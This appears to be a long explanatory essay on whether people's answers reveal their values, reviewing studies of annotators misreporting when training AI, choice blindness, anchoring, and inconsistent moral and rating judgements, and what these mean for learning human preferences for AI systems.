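This group rejected more offers of $3 or less than the control group did. The test statistics imply a gap of a little over a third of a standard deviation. In a second experiment, some participants learned that only other people would face the AI they were training. They rejected unfair offers about as often as those who expected to face it themselves, and each group differed from the control group by roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation.

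*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each. People again rejected more unfair offers when they were training an AI to make proposals, whether or not they stood to benefit. The researchers then invited them back and told them that no AI would learn from their choices this time. Those who had trained an AI earlier still rejected more unfair offers, which the researchers interpret as a habit.

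### A lie, or an answer to another question

These people arguably misreported, since a man who would happily take $2 turns it down so that the AI will learn to be generous. But the notice may also have changed how he understood the question. He is deciding whether he wants the money when there is no notice, but he may be deciding what an AI ought to offer people when there is one. He can answer both questions honestly, because he can want the money and still think that an AI should offer half.

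The people who trained an AI for others had nothing to gain from it, which is evidence against selfish misreporting. They could still have misreported to help others. For example, someone who thought $4 was fair might have rejected it to push the AI towards $5. But the researchers had not told anyone how the AI would learn, so participants had little basis for working out how much to exaggerate.

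*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) used a later design in which selfishness and fairness called for opposite answers. The AI was learning to *respond* to proposals that the participants or others would make in a follow-up session. An AI that had learned to accept low offers would let proposers keep more, so a calculating participant who expected to be a proposer should have accepted low offers, earning money now and more later. Participants rejected them anyway, as one would expect if they were showing the AI how a self-respecting player behaves.

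The habit fits neither account very well. Once the training was over, a strategist had no reason to keep rejecting money, and someone who had been answering a question about AI no longer faced that question. Perhaps the first session changed what people were willing to put up with. Kool offers a simpler explanation in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, suggesting that the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers in people who were not thinking about future consequences. The researchers had not asked participants about their motives. The webcam picture in the 2023 experiments may also have affected participants' choices, since people may behave more virtuously when they feel watched.

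On balance, the evidence suggests, though not conclusively, that people are answering a different question, about how an AI should behave, rather than misreporting selfishly. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that the AI will follow the average answer and others that it will follow the median. People who exaggerate to influence the AI should do so less under the median, while those who sincerely say how an AI should behave should give the same answer under both.

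The 2024 paper describes the changed choices as a problem for systems that aim to learn unbiased representations of human preferences. This treats the control group's choices as the true ones. Those choices are the better guide to which offers a person will accept when no AI is learning, but the choices of people who were thinking about how an AI should treat others may be better evidence for deciding how it should. Annotators who rate chatbots always know that they are training one, so they have no ordinary behaviour to compare with their ratings. The instructions they receive also strongly influence which question they answer.

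### How common it is

Nobody seems to have measured how often paid annotators misreport strategically. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that they may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, and discusses ways to handle this, including payments for truthful answers, but it gives no rates. In the best-known case of people deliberately mistraining a system, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist and antisemitic messages in 2016, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Many of them were probably amusing themselves rather than misreporting their values.

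Most people may not think about their influence at all. In Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), *Opting In?*, participants could agree to let an AI learn from their choices and could also read how it would use them. Most agreed and did not read. They played like people who knew nothing about any training, and only those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. (Readers chose to read, so they may have been different to begin with.)

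A single person also has little reason to exaggerate when answers are averaged. In a survey of 1,000 people, someone who shifts their answer by 50 points moves the average by 0.05 points, which is hardly worth the trouble for an annotator with a quota to meet. An organised group has more reason to try, particularly in a public consultation on a subject its members care about. If 100 of them shift their answers by 50 points, the average moves by 5 points.

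## Sincere answers that are mistaken

Privacy and strategyproof voting can only help when people know their own values and have a reason to hide them. Someone who is sincerely mistaken will give the same wrong answer whether or not the form is anonymous.

### Errors that are not lies

Suppose the egg buyer says that he chooses free-range eggs for the sake of the hens. If he knows that he doesn't care about hens, he is lying. But he may have convinced himself that he does care. He likes to think of himself as kind, so he remembers the weeks when he paid extra and finds excuses for the rest. This is self-deception, which means sincerely believing something false because you want it to be true.

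Or he may not know why he picks that box. Perhaps the shop keeps free-range eggs at eye level and he takes whatever is in front of him. He has no reason to defend this mistake, and would probably laugh if someone pointed out that he had switched brands when the shop moved its shelves.

A person can be biased without believing anything false about himself. Suppose he sees a high number on a raffle ticket and then says he would pay six euros, rather than four, for a box. If he really would pay six at that moment, his answer is accurate. The objection is that the raffle ticket shouldn't have affected what he would pay.

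He believes each of these answers, so none of them is a misreport, but they call for different corrections. If he had never thought about his motives, his receipts might persuade him, whereas if he is deceiving himself he will probably explain the receipts away. Receipts can't show him that he was wrong to be swayed by the raffle ticket.

### Can people be wrong about their own values?

Philosophers use the term *first-person authority* for the special standing people have when they talk about their own minds. If a woman says she is bored, we don't normally ask for evidence. On the strongest version of this view, she cannot be wrong. On a weaker and more plausible version, we should take her word unless we have a specific reason not to. Another reason to defer to people about their values is that saying "honesty matters to me" is partly a decision. The speaker takes on a commitment, and may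 become more honest by trying to live up to it.

People also know more about their own reactions than psychologists once assumed. The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly someone pairs social groups with pleasant or unpleasant words, and psychologists have long debated whether it picks up attitudes that people are unaware of. For *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (2024), Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn combined 17 replications of an experiment in which people predicted their own results for five pairs of groups. Participants predicted the pattern accurately in all 17. (Knowing that one has a reaction is not the same as endorsing it, of course.)

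In their classic 1977 article *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot observe what caused their judgements, and offer whatever explanation sounds plausible. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right. None of them gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

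The shoppers knew which pair they preferred and were wrong only about why. But the reason matters, because a value is something a person cares about *for its own sake*. If the egg buyer is wrong about why he likes free-range eggs, he may also be wrong about whether he values the hens' welfare or his own reputation.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008) that people can be wrong even about what they are feeling right now. A husband might search his feelings and honestly deny that he is angry about doing the dishes again, even though his wife can see from his face that he is.

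Wentworth and Lorell (2024) argue in *We Don't Know Our Own Values* that people hold beliefs about their values and revise them as they would any other belief. For instance, people say that they thought they wanted something until they tried it, or that a goal they had pursued for years was really a social script. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that feelings of reward, such as pleasure and disgust, are the evidence for these beliefs. In one example, a diner enjoys a dish called escamoles and concludes that she values it. Then she learns that escamoles are ant larvae, feels disgusted and concludes that she values the dish less. She later decides that people have a built-in aversion to eating insects, which would explain her disgust whatever her values were, so she partly reverses her second conclusion.

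Statisticians call this "explaining away". Suppose rain and a sprinkler each wet a path on 30% of nights, independently. If the path is wet, there is a 59% chance that it rained. If you then learn that the sprinkler was on, the chance falls back to 30%, because the sprinkler is enough to explain the wet path.

Some readers were unconvinced. One argued that people's values change, rather than that people discover values they had all along. In this reader's view, someone who tries a thing and finds it disappointing has learned about the thing, not about their own values, and a teenager who gives up an ideal has matured. The reply was that the post claims only that our brains treat values as something to learn about, and leaves open whether there are any values there to learn about.

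Another reader pointed out that a person can treat any odd feeling either as interference or as part of their values, and that no evidence could settle which is right. Some people are horrified by the idea of living in a machine that simulates a perfect life, while others would happily enter it if they could forget getting in. In reply, a defender of the post accepted that two people with similar feelings might never agree on this, because they started from different assumptions.

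This is close to Armstrong's view that observation alone cannot determine a person's values. The post argues convincingly that people think they can be wrong about their values, but this does not show that there is always a fact for them to be wrong about. If a person's values are what they would stand by on reflection, they can be wrong about them by mispredicting what they would stand by, just as they can mispredict whether they will enjoy a holiday.

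### Defending the opposite view

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to test how well people know the moral positions they have just stated. They asked 160 people walking through a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated statements about general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can be permissible. The others rated statements about current controversies, such as whether governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

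The questionnaire was on a clipboard. A lightly glued slip of paper on the first page showed some of the statements and covered reversed versions of them. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off the page. When they turned back to the first page, their ratings were next to the reversed statements. Someone who had given an 8 to forbidding mass surveillance now seemed to have given an 8 to permitting it. The experimenter asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which were reversed.

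Participants noticed only 47% of the reversals, even counting those they reported only after the experimenter explained the trick. Of the 160 participants, 69% missed at least one. Three raters who did not know the original answers also read transcripts of the explanations. By their unanimous judgement, 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

Most of these people had originally chosen answers well away from the middle of the scale. The reversals they missed moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. They missed almost a third of the reversals even when their original answer was a 1 or a 9. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing the reversals than anyone else.

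Many people, then, have weak access to a position they stated only minutes earlier. They may have inferred their view from what was on the page, much as they would infer someone else's, and then found reasons for it. Those reasons are poor evidence of what led to the original answer, however fluently people argued for them.

The experiment does not show that they had no position to begin with. Hall and colleagues are reluctant to draw that conclusion, because it would imply that half of the Swedish population has no articulated view on the most visible moral issues of the day. The more strongly people had agreed or disagreed, the more likely they were to notice a reversal, which would be odd if their ratings had been arbitrary. A person can have a view and lose track of it, or see enough merit in both sides to be persuaded to change sides.

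### How long the changes last

The researchers in the park explained the trick straight away, so they couldn't tell whether the new views would have lasted. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, waited a week before telling people. They had 140 participants rate political proposals from 0 to 100 on a tablet. The tablet moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the midpoint, and the participants then went over their answers with an experimenter. They accepted 52% of the false answers as their own. They then rated the same proposals again on paper, once within minutes and once about a week later. The table gives the share of these later ratings that fell on the opposite side of the midpoint from the original answer.

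| What happened to the original answer | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the participant accepted it | 73% | 41% |
| Altered, and the participant corrected it | 10% | 10% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% |

The bottom row is good evidence that people did have positions. When nobody tampered with their answers, they took the same side almost nine times out of ten, even after a week.

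Half of the participants only had to confirm each answer, while the others also had to explain it. Compared with answers that people had corrected, the accepted ones shifted within minutes by about 17 points when people had only confirmed them and by about 26 points when they had also explained them. A second experiment with 232 people had the same results.

Asking people whether a summary of their views is right is an imperfect way to check what they value. OpenAI's researchers, who had inferred general rules from participants' comments, wrote that they would have needed to go back to the participants to confirm the rules. That is a sensible precaution, but some people will accept a wrong summary, and asking them to explain the view they accepted may lead them to adopt it.

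The method also works on religious beliefs. McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *I once was blind*, reversed people's answers to questions such as whether there is life after death. Participants' religious attitudes then moved toward the reversed answers by more than one standard deviation. Religious participants were no less likely than atheists to notice the reversals.

The effect on voting is less consistent. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered voters' answers on policy to place the voters in the opposing political camp. The voters noticed no more than 22% of the changes, and some changed their voting intentions. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran a similar experiment before Argentina's 2015 presidential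 election. Online, 2,472 people completed the version with reversed answers and left 55% of the reversals uncorrected. The researchers then told them that their views were closer to the views of the candidate they opposed. Only 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of a control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The Argentine voters caught more reversals on the issues that mattered most to their side. Government supporters were better at spotting them on the distribution of wealth, and opposition supporters on corruption. When people did not ask to change a reversed answer, their confidence in it averaged 74 out of 100, compared with 80 for similar answers they had really given. Rieznik and colleagues take this as a sign that people detected the change unconsciously. But the online version moved answers only just past the midpoint, to 40 or 60, so some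 people may have noticed the change but not thought it worth correcting.

### Noticing without saying so

Perhaps many of the people in these experiments noticed the change and kept quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes two experiments that tested this possibility. Researchers at the University of Tübingen asked 64 people to choose one picture from each of a series of pairs, and then explain each choice while looking at the picture they had chosen. For eight of the choices, the computer showed the other picture instead.

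With colour photographs, participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. But after the researchers explained the swaps, participants could pick out 83% of those they had let pass. Nine of the ten people who had never objected said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Others had assumed they had pressed the wrong key. People's pupils widen when they are surprised, and participants' pupils also widened when the wrong picture appeared, whether or not the participants said anything.

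In the second experiment, which used black-and-white photographs of faces, people could pick out only 29% of the swaps they had not reported. Combining the two experiments, the researchers estimate that people had noticed 65.5% of the unreported swaps. The share evidently depends a lot on how memorable the pictures are.

Nobody seems to have run the same test on moral opinions. Some of the people in the park probably noticed and were too polite to say so. Politeness is less likely to explain the results of Strandberg and colleagues, because someone who had silently spotted a false answer would have little reason to repeat it on a fresh form a week later. The Tübingen researchers suggest that such people changed their minds. If so, they knew their original views better than Hall and colleagues supposed, but gave them up very easily.

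### Three ways to shift a price

Someone who learns about the slip of paper can usually see for themselves that they defended the wrong answer. What makes a biased answer wrong is less obvious.

Armstrong explored this with *anchoring*, the tendency to offer more for a product after hearing a high number than after hearing a low one, even if the number is irrelevant. He described three versions of the experiment. In the first, which is the usual one, people in a calm, formal setting hear a random number before making an offer. In the second, the seller compliments or insults them first. In the third, they also know that the whole exchange, including their decision, will be broadcast to the world.

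Armstrong did not run the second and third versions, but was willing to bet that people would pay more after a compliment than after an insult. Suppose that, across the three versions, a woman offers €12 for a mug after the high number or the compliment, and €8 after the low number or the insult. Most people would say that the random number biased her. But if she knew the public was watching, it would be perfectly reasonable to offer less to someone who had just insulted her. Armstrong placed the private insult somewhere between a bias and a reasonable response.

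Her offers alone do not justify treating these cases differently, because the same two descriptions fit all of her offers in each version. In Armstrong's terms, her reward function might contain only the mug, which is worth €10 to her, while her planner mistakenly adds or subtracts €2 depending on what happened just before. Or her reward function might also include what happened, so that buying the mug really is worth €12 to her in one situation and €8 in the other, and her planner makes no mistakes.

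We choose between them using what we already believe about people. We know they care about their dignity and what others think of them, and we don't know anyone who wants to buy mugs at prices close to the last number they heard. Armstrong suggests that we understand ourselves through stories involving a few strong emotions, such as shame and joy. We call an influence a preference if it fits one of those stories, and a quirk or a bias if it doesn't. He admits that this is vague, but it explains why the standard experiment seems so clear-cut, since its designers have removed everything that people might have feelings about.

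So calling an influence on someone's values a bias presupposes a view of what that person cares about. This doesn't hold for questions of fact. If a random number changes the woman's guess at the height of a tower, one can measure the tower and see that she was wrong. Part of her offer for the mug may also rest on a belief about what mugs usually cost, which she could correct by looking in other shops, but no measurement will show how much she ought to want the mug.

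### Paying to go round in circles

The money pump is the standard attempt to identify irrational behaviour using logic, without assuming anything about what people care about. Joe Carlsmith describes it as a sequence of actions that brings you back to where you started with less money. Suppose a man prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple. He has an apple, and pays €1 to swap it for a cherry, €1 to swap the cherry for a banana, and €1 to swap the banana for an apple. He now has his apple back and is €3 poorer.

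One of Armstrong's readers objected that this might be rational if the man enjoys the swapping. He would then be buying entertainment, like someone who pays €3 to ride a Ferris wheel and gets off where he got on. An observer who did not know that people enjoy such rides might think the fairground was exploiting them. Similarly, someone who enjoyed being influenced by random numbers might sensibly pay extra for the experience.

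Hardly anybody has such tastes, and if we could invent them freely, we could make any behaviour look rational. But we need a reason to rule them out, and the man's choices don't provide one. The reader concluded that the reason has to come from psychology, from an account of what sorts of things people care about.

### Do people agree about what counts as a bias?

One could reply that this hardly matters in practice, because people largely agree about which influences are biases. Armstrong accepts much of this reply. He had never heard anyone defend anchoring on random numbers, and he notes that people judge one another's values and rationality all the time and often agree. A developer could therefore build in the assumption that random numbers are irrelevant to what people value, and almost nobody would object.

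But agreement of this kind suggests that on some points we share a view of what people care about. It doesn't show that we can identify biases without such a view. A shared view is useful where we have one, and we probably have one for many of the effects that psychologists study in laboratories, since they have often designed their experiments so that nothing anyone cares about depends on the irrelevant detail.

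People agree less about influences that engage their feelings. When the seller is rude in private, some will say the woman should ignore the insult because the mug is the same, while others will say she has every right to hold it against him. Even specialists disagree about what counts as good reasoning. Waldmann (2011) notes in *Neurath's ship* that psychologists judge people's thinking by normative theories that come in many competing variants.

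People are likely to disagree most about which answers are mistaken on the questions where an AI system most needs guidance. Irving and Askell, for example, count favouring one's own group among the biases that make people's answers unreliable. Many people would agree if the group were a race. But someone who gives more to a cousin than to a stranger in greater need may call it loyalty, and still stand by it after years of thought. A developer who corrects the training data for this "bias" would remove something that person values, though an impartial utilitarian would say that leaving it in treats a mistake as a value.

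## Inconsistent answers, and questions on which people have no view

A developer needs some view of what a person cares about to call their answer biased. Contradictions seem easier to find, since the developer only has to compare the person's answers with one another. But answers can conflict for several reasons, and some of those reasons are not faults.

### Four kinds of conflict

Suppose a supermarket asks the egg buyer whether it should stop selling eggs from caged hens. He says yes on Monday and no on Thursday, though nothing relevant happened in between. The question is unreliable, at least when the supermarket asks it of him.

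His answer may also depend on the wording. He says no if asked whether the shop should drop these eggs, and no again if asked whether it should keep them. Psychologists call it a *framing effect* when two descriptions of the same thing lead people to different choices. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether the ratings used in AI training reflect real preferences, includes a well-known medical example in which people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate.

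Or his preferences may go round in a circle, like those of the man who paid to swap fruit: organic eggs over free-range, free-range over caged, and caged over organic. This is a problem for training a reward model, because the model gives each option a single number, and no three numbers fit these answers. If the model uses the Boltzmann formula, the best fit gives all three boxes the same value and predicts a 50% chance for every choice, so the model can't distinguish his firm preferences from random choices.

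Finally, he may change his mind. If he visits a farm in March and from then on wants the shop to stop selling the eggs, his answers in February and April will conflict, but both may have been correct when he gave them.

### Answering without an opinion

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several issues, people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly correlated. He concluded that many respondents had no opinion. Survey researchers call an answer given without an opinion a *non-attitude*. According to the research that Ghafouri and colleagues review, people give these answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can dramatically change the distribution of answers. Non-attitudes also don't predict what people do or fit with their opinions on related matters.

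A person with a firm view can answer a vague question differently in spring and autumn because they interpret it differently each time. A weak correlation between answers given at different times therefore does not prove that people have no opinion.

A person can also be somewhere between having a view and having none. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often put a preference together while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind, rather than drawing on a complete set they already have. A preference formed this way is called a *constructed preference*. The political scientist John Zaller gave a similar account of political opinion, in which people hold many conflicting considerations and draw on a few of them each time they answer.

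Suppose the egg buyer knows six reasons for dropping caged eggs and four against. Each time someone asks whether he should drop them, three of the ten come to mind at random, and he goes with the majority. He will say yes two times out of three, but any two of his answers will agree only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for somebody with no opinion who tossed a coin. So asking twice hardly helps to distinguish him from the coin-tosser, and it would take dozens of repetitions to be fairly confident that he leans towards yes. Mentioning the price of eggs in the question could also bring different reasons to mind and change which way he leans.

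Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein had shown in 1971 that a preference can even reverse when people express it in a different form. For example, one gamble might offer a 90% chance of winning €10 and another a 10% chance of winning €90, so that both pay €9 on average. A woman choosing between them may well take the first. But if she has to name the lowest price at which she would sell each gamble, she may ask €8 for the first and €12 for the second, perhaps because thinking about prices makes her think about the €90.

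Her answers form a circle, like the egg buyer's. She chooses the likely gamble over the long shot, values the long shot at €12, prefers €12 to €8, and values the likely gamble at €8. To find her "real" preference, an observer has to decide whether her choices or her prices reveal it better. AI developers similarly have to decide whether to have annotators choose between two responses or score each one separately.

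### Who should get the kidney?

In two studies, overlapping groups of researchers, most of them at Duke University, repeatedly asked people the same moral questions. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) described pairs of invented patients and asked which of them should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two experiments, the descriptions gave each patient's weight, number of elderly dependants and time already spent waiting, as well as the years of life the patient would gain and the hours they could work afterwards.

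Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the position of the patients and the order of the features to make people less likely to recognise the repeated pairs. The results cover the 52 of the 82 recruits who answered at least half of the questions.

On three easy repeated pairs, participants made their usual choice between 99.0% and 99.6% of the time. In one of these, both patients would gain ten years, but one had normal weight and had waited seven years, while the other was morbidly obese and had waited one. On three harder repeated pairs, participants made their usual choice between 85.8% and 87.9% of the time. They split 53 to 47 on a hard pair in which one patient would gain 20 years and had no dependants, while the other would gain only ten but had a dependant and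 had waited longer.

These percentages make people sound more consistent than they were, because a person's "usual" choice is the one they made more often. Somebody who tossed a coin each time would still average about 59% over 20 repetitions. If a person makes their usual choice 86% of the time, two of their answers to the same pair, picked at random, will conflict about 24% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

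The measure also ignores the order of the answers. Someone who chose patient A in the first five sessions and patient B in the last five scores 50%, the same as someone who switched at every session, even though the first person probably changed their mind and the second probably didn't.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each participant's answers in each session, and used the models to compare every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions gave the same result for 79.6% of pairs. Some disagreement is inevitable when each model is fitted to at most 60 answers, so the researchers ran the same procedure on simulated people who followed one fixed rule without error. For those models, the figure was 88.6%. The nine-point difference is a rough measure of how much the real participants varied between sessions.

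Models of *different* participants agreed 73.4% of the time, so people seemed to resemble their earlier selves only slightly more than they resembled strangers. These figures probably understate the difference, because the models of different participants each used all of a person's sessions, and the extra data should make them less erratic and so more likely to agree.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with eight features and 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when nearly all the features favoured the same patient.

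The larger study also gives some evidence about whether people were changing their minds. If they were doing so gradually, their answers should differ more between sessions ten days apart than between sessions two days apart, whereas random fluctuation around a fixed view would produce no such trend. Keswani and colleagues found that models of the same person agreed less as the time between sessions increased, but the correlation was only −0.12, so elapsed time explains very little of the variation in agreement. The study also took at most about two weeks, which is a short time for a person's moral outlook to change.

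People whose answers to the repeated pairs were relatively stable relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, which would make their later answers the better guide, or they may have grown tired of reading eight features per patient, which would make the earlier ones better. Their choices would look the same either way, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need people's reasons as well as their choices.

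The least stable people weighted the features quite differently from one session to the next. One common type of model, trained on a person's own answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the most stable group.

### Ratings of AI outputs

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar inconsistency in two existing datasets of the kind developers use to train AI. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and scored up to four replies to each opening message on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100. For *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 requests to an AI system for harmfulness, from 0 to 100.

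Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find items with similar wording and counted an inconsistency whenever an annotator scored two such items at least 15 points apart. By this measure, the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

Both figures probably overstate the problem. The paper's main count for PRISM found 136 inconsistencies among 683 similar pairs, or 20%. An appendix uses the same similarity threshold but counts 43,933 pairs, of which 55% were inconsistent. The median of 56.4% seems to come from this larger count. PRISM has 8,011 conversations, and four replies to one message make six pairs, which would give about 48,000 pairs. So the larger count probably consists mostly of different replies to the same message, which annotators were supposed to score differently. Even in the smaller count, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent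 pairs had identical replies.

The PluriHarms figure rests on only seven pairs of requests, and in four of them the two requests differed in substance. In one pair, the first request was about how a school records grades and the second was about what personal details it keeps about pupils. The other three pairs are a better test because each contains roughly the same request in different words.

| Subject of the two requests | Average harm ratings | Up to 15 points apart | 16–30 apart | More than 30 apart |
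|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 89% | 6% | 5% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 63% | 14% | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 58% | 18% | 24% |

Across the three, about 29% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 15 points. One annotator gave 100, the most harmful rating, to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same person gave 0, or harmless, to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron while suppressing automatic shutdown. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and some annotators may have read the mention of power output as ordinary engineering. Still, such different ratings for these two requests are hard to defend.

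For a stricter test, the researchers looked for people in PRISM who had given scores at least 15 points apart to the same reply, from the same model, to the same message. They found 44 cases. In one, an annotator scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 cases, including this one, as non-attitudes, and 14 as constructed preferences. In one of those 14, a person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. Such a reply can seem either balanced or evasive. Another four cases looked like mistakes, such as a high score for a reply that merely repeated the user's message. In the remaining case, the annotator seemed to have a real but unsettled view.

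This does not show that non-attitudes cause most inconsistency in AI training data. The researchers examined only 44 cases, all selected because people had been inconsistent. Eighteen were greetings, thanks and similar small talk, which the researchers classified as non-attitudes because they could not imagine anyone having a preference about them. Only four cases concerned values, and the researchers classified none of them as non-attitudes. Annotators also scored opening replies side by side, so the same greeting might have got 100 beside three worse replies and 10 beside three better ones.

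### Do inconsistent people change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues' results also show that removing the less consistent half of annotators changes the majority verdict on harmfulness for 17 of the 150 PluriHarms requests, or about 11%. They drew annotators in groups of five, counted a request as harmful if most of the group scored it above the midpoint, and compared the verdicts with those of groups drawn from everyone. Groups drawn only from the less consistent half reached a different verdict on 11 requests. The paper reports that removing the most inconsistent annotators reverses the verdict for 18.6% of requests, but that figure appears to be the sum of the two differences, 28 out of 150.

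Inconsistency also has a different meaning in this analysis, which compares how widely an annotator's scores vary within a theme, such as privacy or harm to children, with how widely they vary across requests picked at random. But Li and colleagues had deliberately written requests at many levels of harm, so a careful annotator should score some requests on a theme much higher than others. An annotator who condemns every request on a theme may count as more consistent than one who distinguishes a worried parent's question from a predator's.

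The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency makes the pooled verdicts too permissive. That would follow if the consistent annotators were closer to the truth, but they may just have distinguished less between requests. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering annotators by consistency produces better models.

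### Averaging the answers

A common reply is that individual inconsistency hardly matters because it averages out. *LLMAdBench*, a 2026 study of advertising in chatbot answers, supports this. Its researchers repeatedly split their annotations into random halves and estimated people's preferences from each half. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the two halves matched at 0.975 when the chatbot's answers labelled the advertising and at 0.966 when they did not.

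A stable total can still be misleading. Suppose 20 of 100 annotators have a view and all prefer response A, while the other 80 guess. A gets about 60 votes, so the public looks divided, although everyone with a view agrees. If 70% of those guessing pick whichever response appears first, and B appears first, B wins by 56 votes to 44. Another 100 annotators would give much the same result.

Researchers can remove this bias by shuffling the order of the responses. Wording effects are harder to remove. The average scores for the two reactor requests differed by 15 points, so asking more people about one of them would not have brought its score closer to the other's. Averaging across people also doesn't help an AI assistant that is supposed to follow one person's values.

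Another reply is that the usual models of choice already allow for inconsistency. According to the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, someone who chooses the same patient 86% of the time values that choice about 1.8 units more than the alternative. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this approach is often reasonable. An annotator who prefers one response in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and a developer can defensibly train on it.

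The formula works less well for someone who chooses each option half the time. She may be torn between two things she cares about deeply, she may not care about either, or she may always choose A under one wording and B under another. The formula assigns the two options equal value in all three cases. A developer could add a term for the effect of wording, but would need answers to both wordings to estimate it, and would have to decide that the difference in wording shouldn't matter.

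### Careless or torn

Some annotators must have been inattentive, such as the one who gave a middling score to a reply that only repeated the question. But inattention does not explain the pattern in the kidney studies. In the larger experiment by Boerstler and colleagues, participants departed from their usual answer at most 1% of the time on easy pairs. If they were equally inattentive on hard pairs, inattention would account for about one of the 14 percentage points of instability there.

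Unusual answers to the hard pairs also took longer, a median of eight seconds compared with six for usual ones. Participants had to confirm every choice, and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Haste may still contribute for some people. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, the people who were least stable on both measures spent less time on each pair than those who changed their answers but kept roughly the same model.

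A better explanation is that people change their answers when the choice is close. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a model to each person's answers and used it to score both patients in a pair. On the hard pairs, a person changed their answer more often when the two scores were closer (the correlation between stability and the difference in scores was 0.43). Keswani and colleagues found a similar link using models fitted only to pairs that were not repeated.

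Ratings of AI responses may follow the same pattern. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. When they had first called one response only "slightly better", their answers were too inconsistent to use, so the researchers tested their models only on comparisons where people had called one "much better". The sample is tiny, but the result is what one would expect.

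When a question offers only two options, someone who is torn between them may represent their view most accurately by giving different answers at different times. Some researchers therefore offer a third option, such as tossing a coin. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) found that language models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely took such an option, whereas people did express indecision. Training the models on a small set of human decisions made them express indecision more often, though still not quite as people do.

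Instability in hard cases is often not an error, but it is still a problem for anyone trying to learn a person's values, because hard cases are the most informative. Nearly everyone gives the kidney to a patient who comes out ahead on every relevant factor, so those answers reveal little about how a person weighs ten years of life against two years of waiting. Discarding the unstable answers would leave a developer with mostly easy comparisons. And though a participant may be happy to leave a close call to chance, Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients will care a great deal about the outcome.

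### Consistent answers can still be wrong

Even these tests can't be run on most training datasets, because the same person rarely rates the same output twice. Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating 5% to 8% of items. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. The repeated items would show which people are answering almost at random, but not whether the others are reporting their values.

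Inconsistency limits how strongly people's answers can correlate with their values. Suppose people answer the same questions twice, their values stay the same, and their errors on the two occasions are unrelated. The correlation between their answers and their values can then be no higher than the square root of the correlation between the two rounds. If the rounds correlate at 0.49, for example, the answers can correlate with the values at 0.7 at most. Consistent answers can still be a poor measure of values, because a person can repeat the same error every time.

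People can misunderstand a question and still answer it consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of annotators rating how "helpful" a response is. One takes the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each might give the same ratings next month, and a developer who compared their ratings would see a disagreement about values, though the annotators may only disagree about what "helpful" means.

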